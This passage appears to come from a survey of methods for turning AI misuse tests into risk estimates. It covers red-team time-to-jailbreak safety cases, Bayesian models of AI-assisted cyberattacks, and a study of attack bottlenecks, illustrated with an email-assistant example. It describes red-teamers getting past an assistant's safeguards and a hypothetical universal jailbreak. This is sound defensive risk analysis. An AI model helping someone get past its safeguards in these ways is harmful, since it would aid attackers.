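Another way to turn tests of AI systems into estimates of risk is to ask how much time safeguards add to an attack. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

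Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get answers to them, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer tests some safeguards separately. For instance, red-team members keep their accounts when the system would have banned them, and the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account.

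The next step is to work out how the lost time changes the risk. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra days needed to get r requests past them:

```
chance of success with safeguards after  r/Q + E(r)  days
    =  chance of success without safeguards after  r/Q  days

yearly risk  =  attempts per year  x  damage per success
                x  average chance of success over the time novices will spend
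```

Suppose a novice needs answers to 40 requests and can make two a day, so that the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after 50 days. If 60% of novices would keep going for 20 days but only 10% for 50, the safeguards stop five out of six of those who would otherwise have got that far. (These numbers are invented too.)

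This approach accounts for persistent attackers better than a success rate for a fixed number of attempts. Applied to the email company's figures, and assuming attempts are independent, it shows that an attacker needs on average about 3 mails to succeed with no defences, 17 with approval, and 33 with both the filter and approval. Whether needing 33 mails would deter an attacker depends on how long each takes to write and whether the company notices the failed attempts.

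The model also includes the developer's response. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to fix a dangerous weakness or restrict access within a month. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard appears, and the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so responding within a month is fast enough. An attack that needs only a few days would leave the developer no time to react. The email assistant is vulnerable to such a fast attack because a single successful email is enough.

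Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, though a developer can make them all conservative. One is that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Another is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The attacker in this model can give up but can't look for another route. In the game with one attempt, the filter was a poor addition to approval because the attacker could switch routes. Clymer and colleagues describe their result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and add that too much caution could burden companies with false alarms.

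### Bayesian models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI adds to the yearly damage from cyberattacks. They considered attack trees but rejected them because a tree for one typical network would miss the variety of real networks, data on specific set-ups is scarce, and a detailed tree would need more estimates than experts could supply. These are good reasons when modelling thousands of victims, but they matter less for a company that is scoring its own assistant and knows how it works.

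They built nine models instead, each for one kind of attack, such as ransomware against small firms:

```
yearly damage  =  attackers  x  attempts per attacker
                  x  chance of success  x  damage per success
```

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of each step, with the steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one worked, which avoids treating the steps as independent. Where a step offers several techniques, the models distinguish an attacker who can try them all from one who must pick one. The email example makes the same distinction when it limits the attacker to one route.

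The procedure starts with a baseline that assumes no useful AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes how experts then re-estimate each factor for AI systems at given levels of benchmark performance. For the ransomware model, nine cybersecurity experts each had to make 50 estimates and give a range for every one. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. Each draw took its values for all the factors from a single expert, so that the expert's optimism or pessimism carried through the whole calculation.

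For the other eight models, the estimates came from a language model instead of human experts. On the ransomware model, where both sets of estimates exist, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when estimates are multiplied. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37. In the results, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the language model's.

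The AI of late 2025 even reduced the estimated risk in two of the nine models. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's estimates, which often had narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline's. Those ranges left out the rare, very large losses that had raised the baseline's average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

They also measured how much each of the four factors contributed to the uncertainty in the total, and found that the contributions were similar. The email company could make its score much less uncertain by finding out how many attempts attackers make, but no single measurement would help as much in these models.

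In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also use Bayesian networks, but for setting limits on risk. They want regulators and developers to state these limits as probabilities instead of phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Their networks can include defences as nodes and take in new evidence, and they work through phishing as an example. However, an ordinary Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent a filter and attacks that keep changing in response to each other. An attack-defence tree can show these responses in sequence, as far down as the analyst draws it.

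The workshop paper found related weaknesses across the field. Most models describe one likely attack against a fixed defence, and most assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Without that assumption, a modeller has to consider whether each pair of inputs is correlated, and the number of pairs rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

### Finding the steps that AI makes cheaper

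In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examine how much time, money and skill an attack takes. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. For each, they used records of past breaches and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take the most time, money or skill. AI that reduces these demands at a bottleneck matters more than AI that speeds up a stage that was already easy.

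They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model that is now far out of date, on 50 hacking challenges related to these bottlenecks. It solved 11. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40% of attempts) and least often at exploiting software flaws (about 6%). The method is meant to produce a "cost differential score" for how much a model could lower attackers' costs, but the published results are mainly success rates on the challenges and a chart of where costs might fall.

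The method could show the email company which leaves of its tree to update when a new model comes out. For example, if AI made convincing emails much cheaper to write, the company should assume more attempts. But it would still have to put the new figures into a tree or some other model of the whole attack before choosing which defence to buy, because the attacker may have a better route elsewhere.

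### Using more than one model

These methods suit different decisions:

| Method | What it estimates | How the attacker can respond to a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-defence game | best purchase for one system | switch routes or defeat the defence |
| Clymer and colleagues | yearly harm that an assistant adds | spend more time or give up |
| Murray and colleagues | yearly damage from one kind of attack | no response; the defences are fixed |
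| Rodriguez and colleagues | stages of an attack that AI makes cheaper | no response; each test covers one stage |

The workshop's participants expected the field to need several models, as climate science does. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still be useful if they rank the possible defences in the same order. That is a reasonable hope, but in the email example the order can change even when the analyst keeps the same tree and changes a single input. The best purchase differs among the three versions, but the worst in all of them is the second login factor on its own, because the attacker would just send an email.
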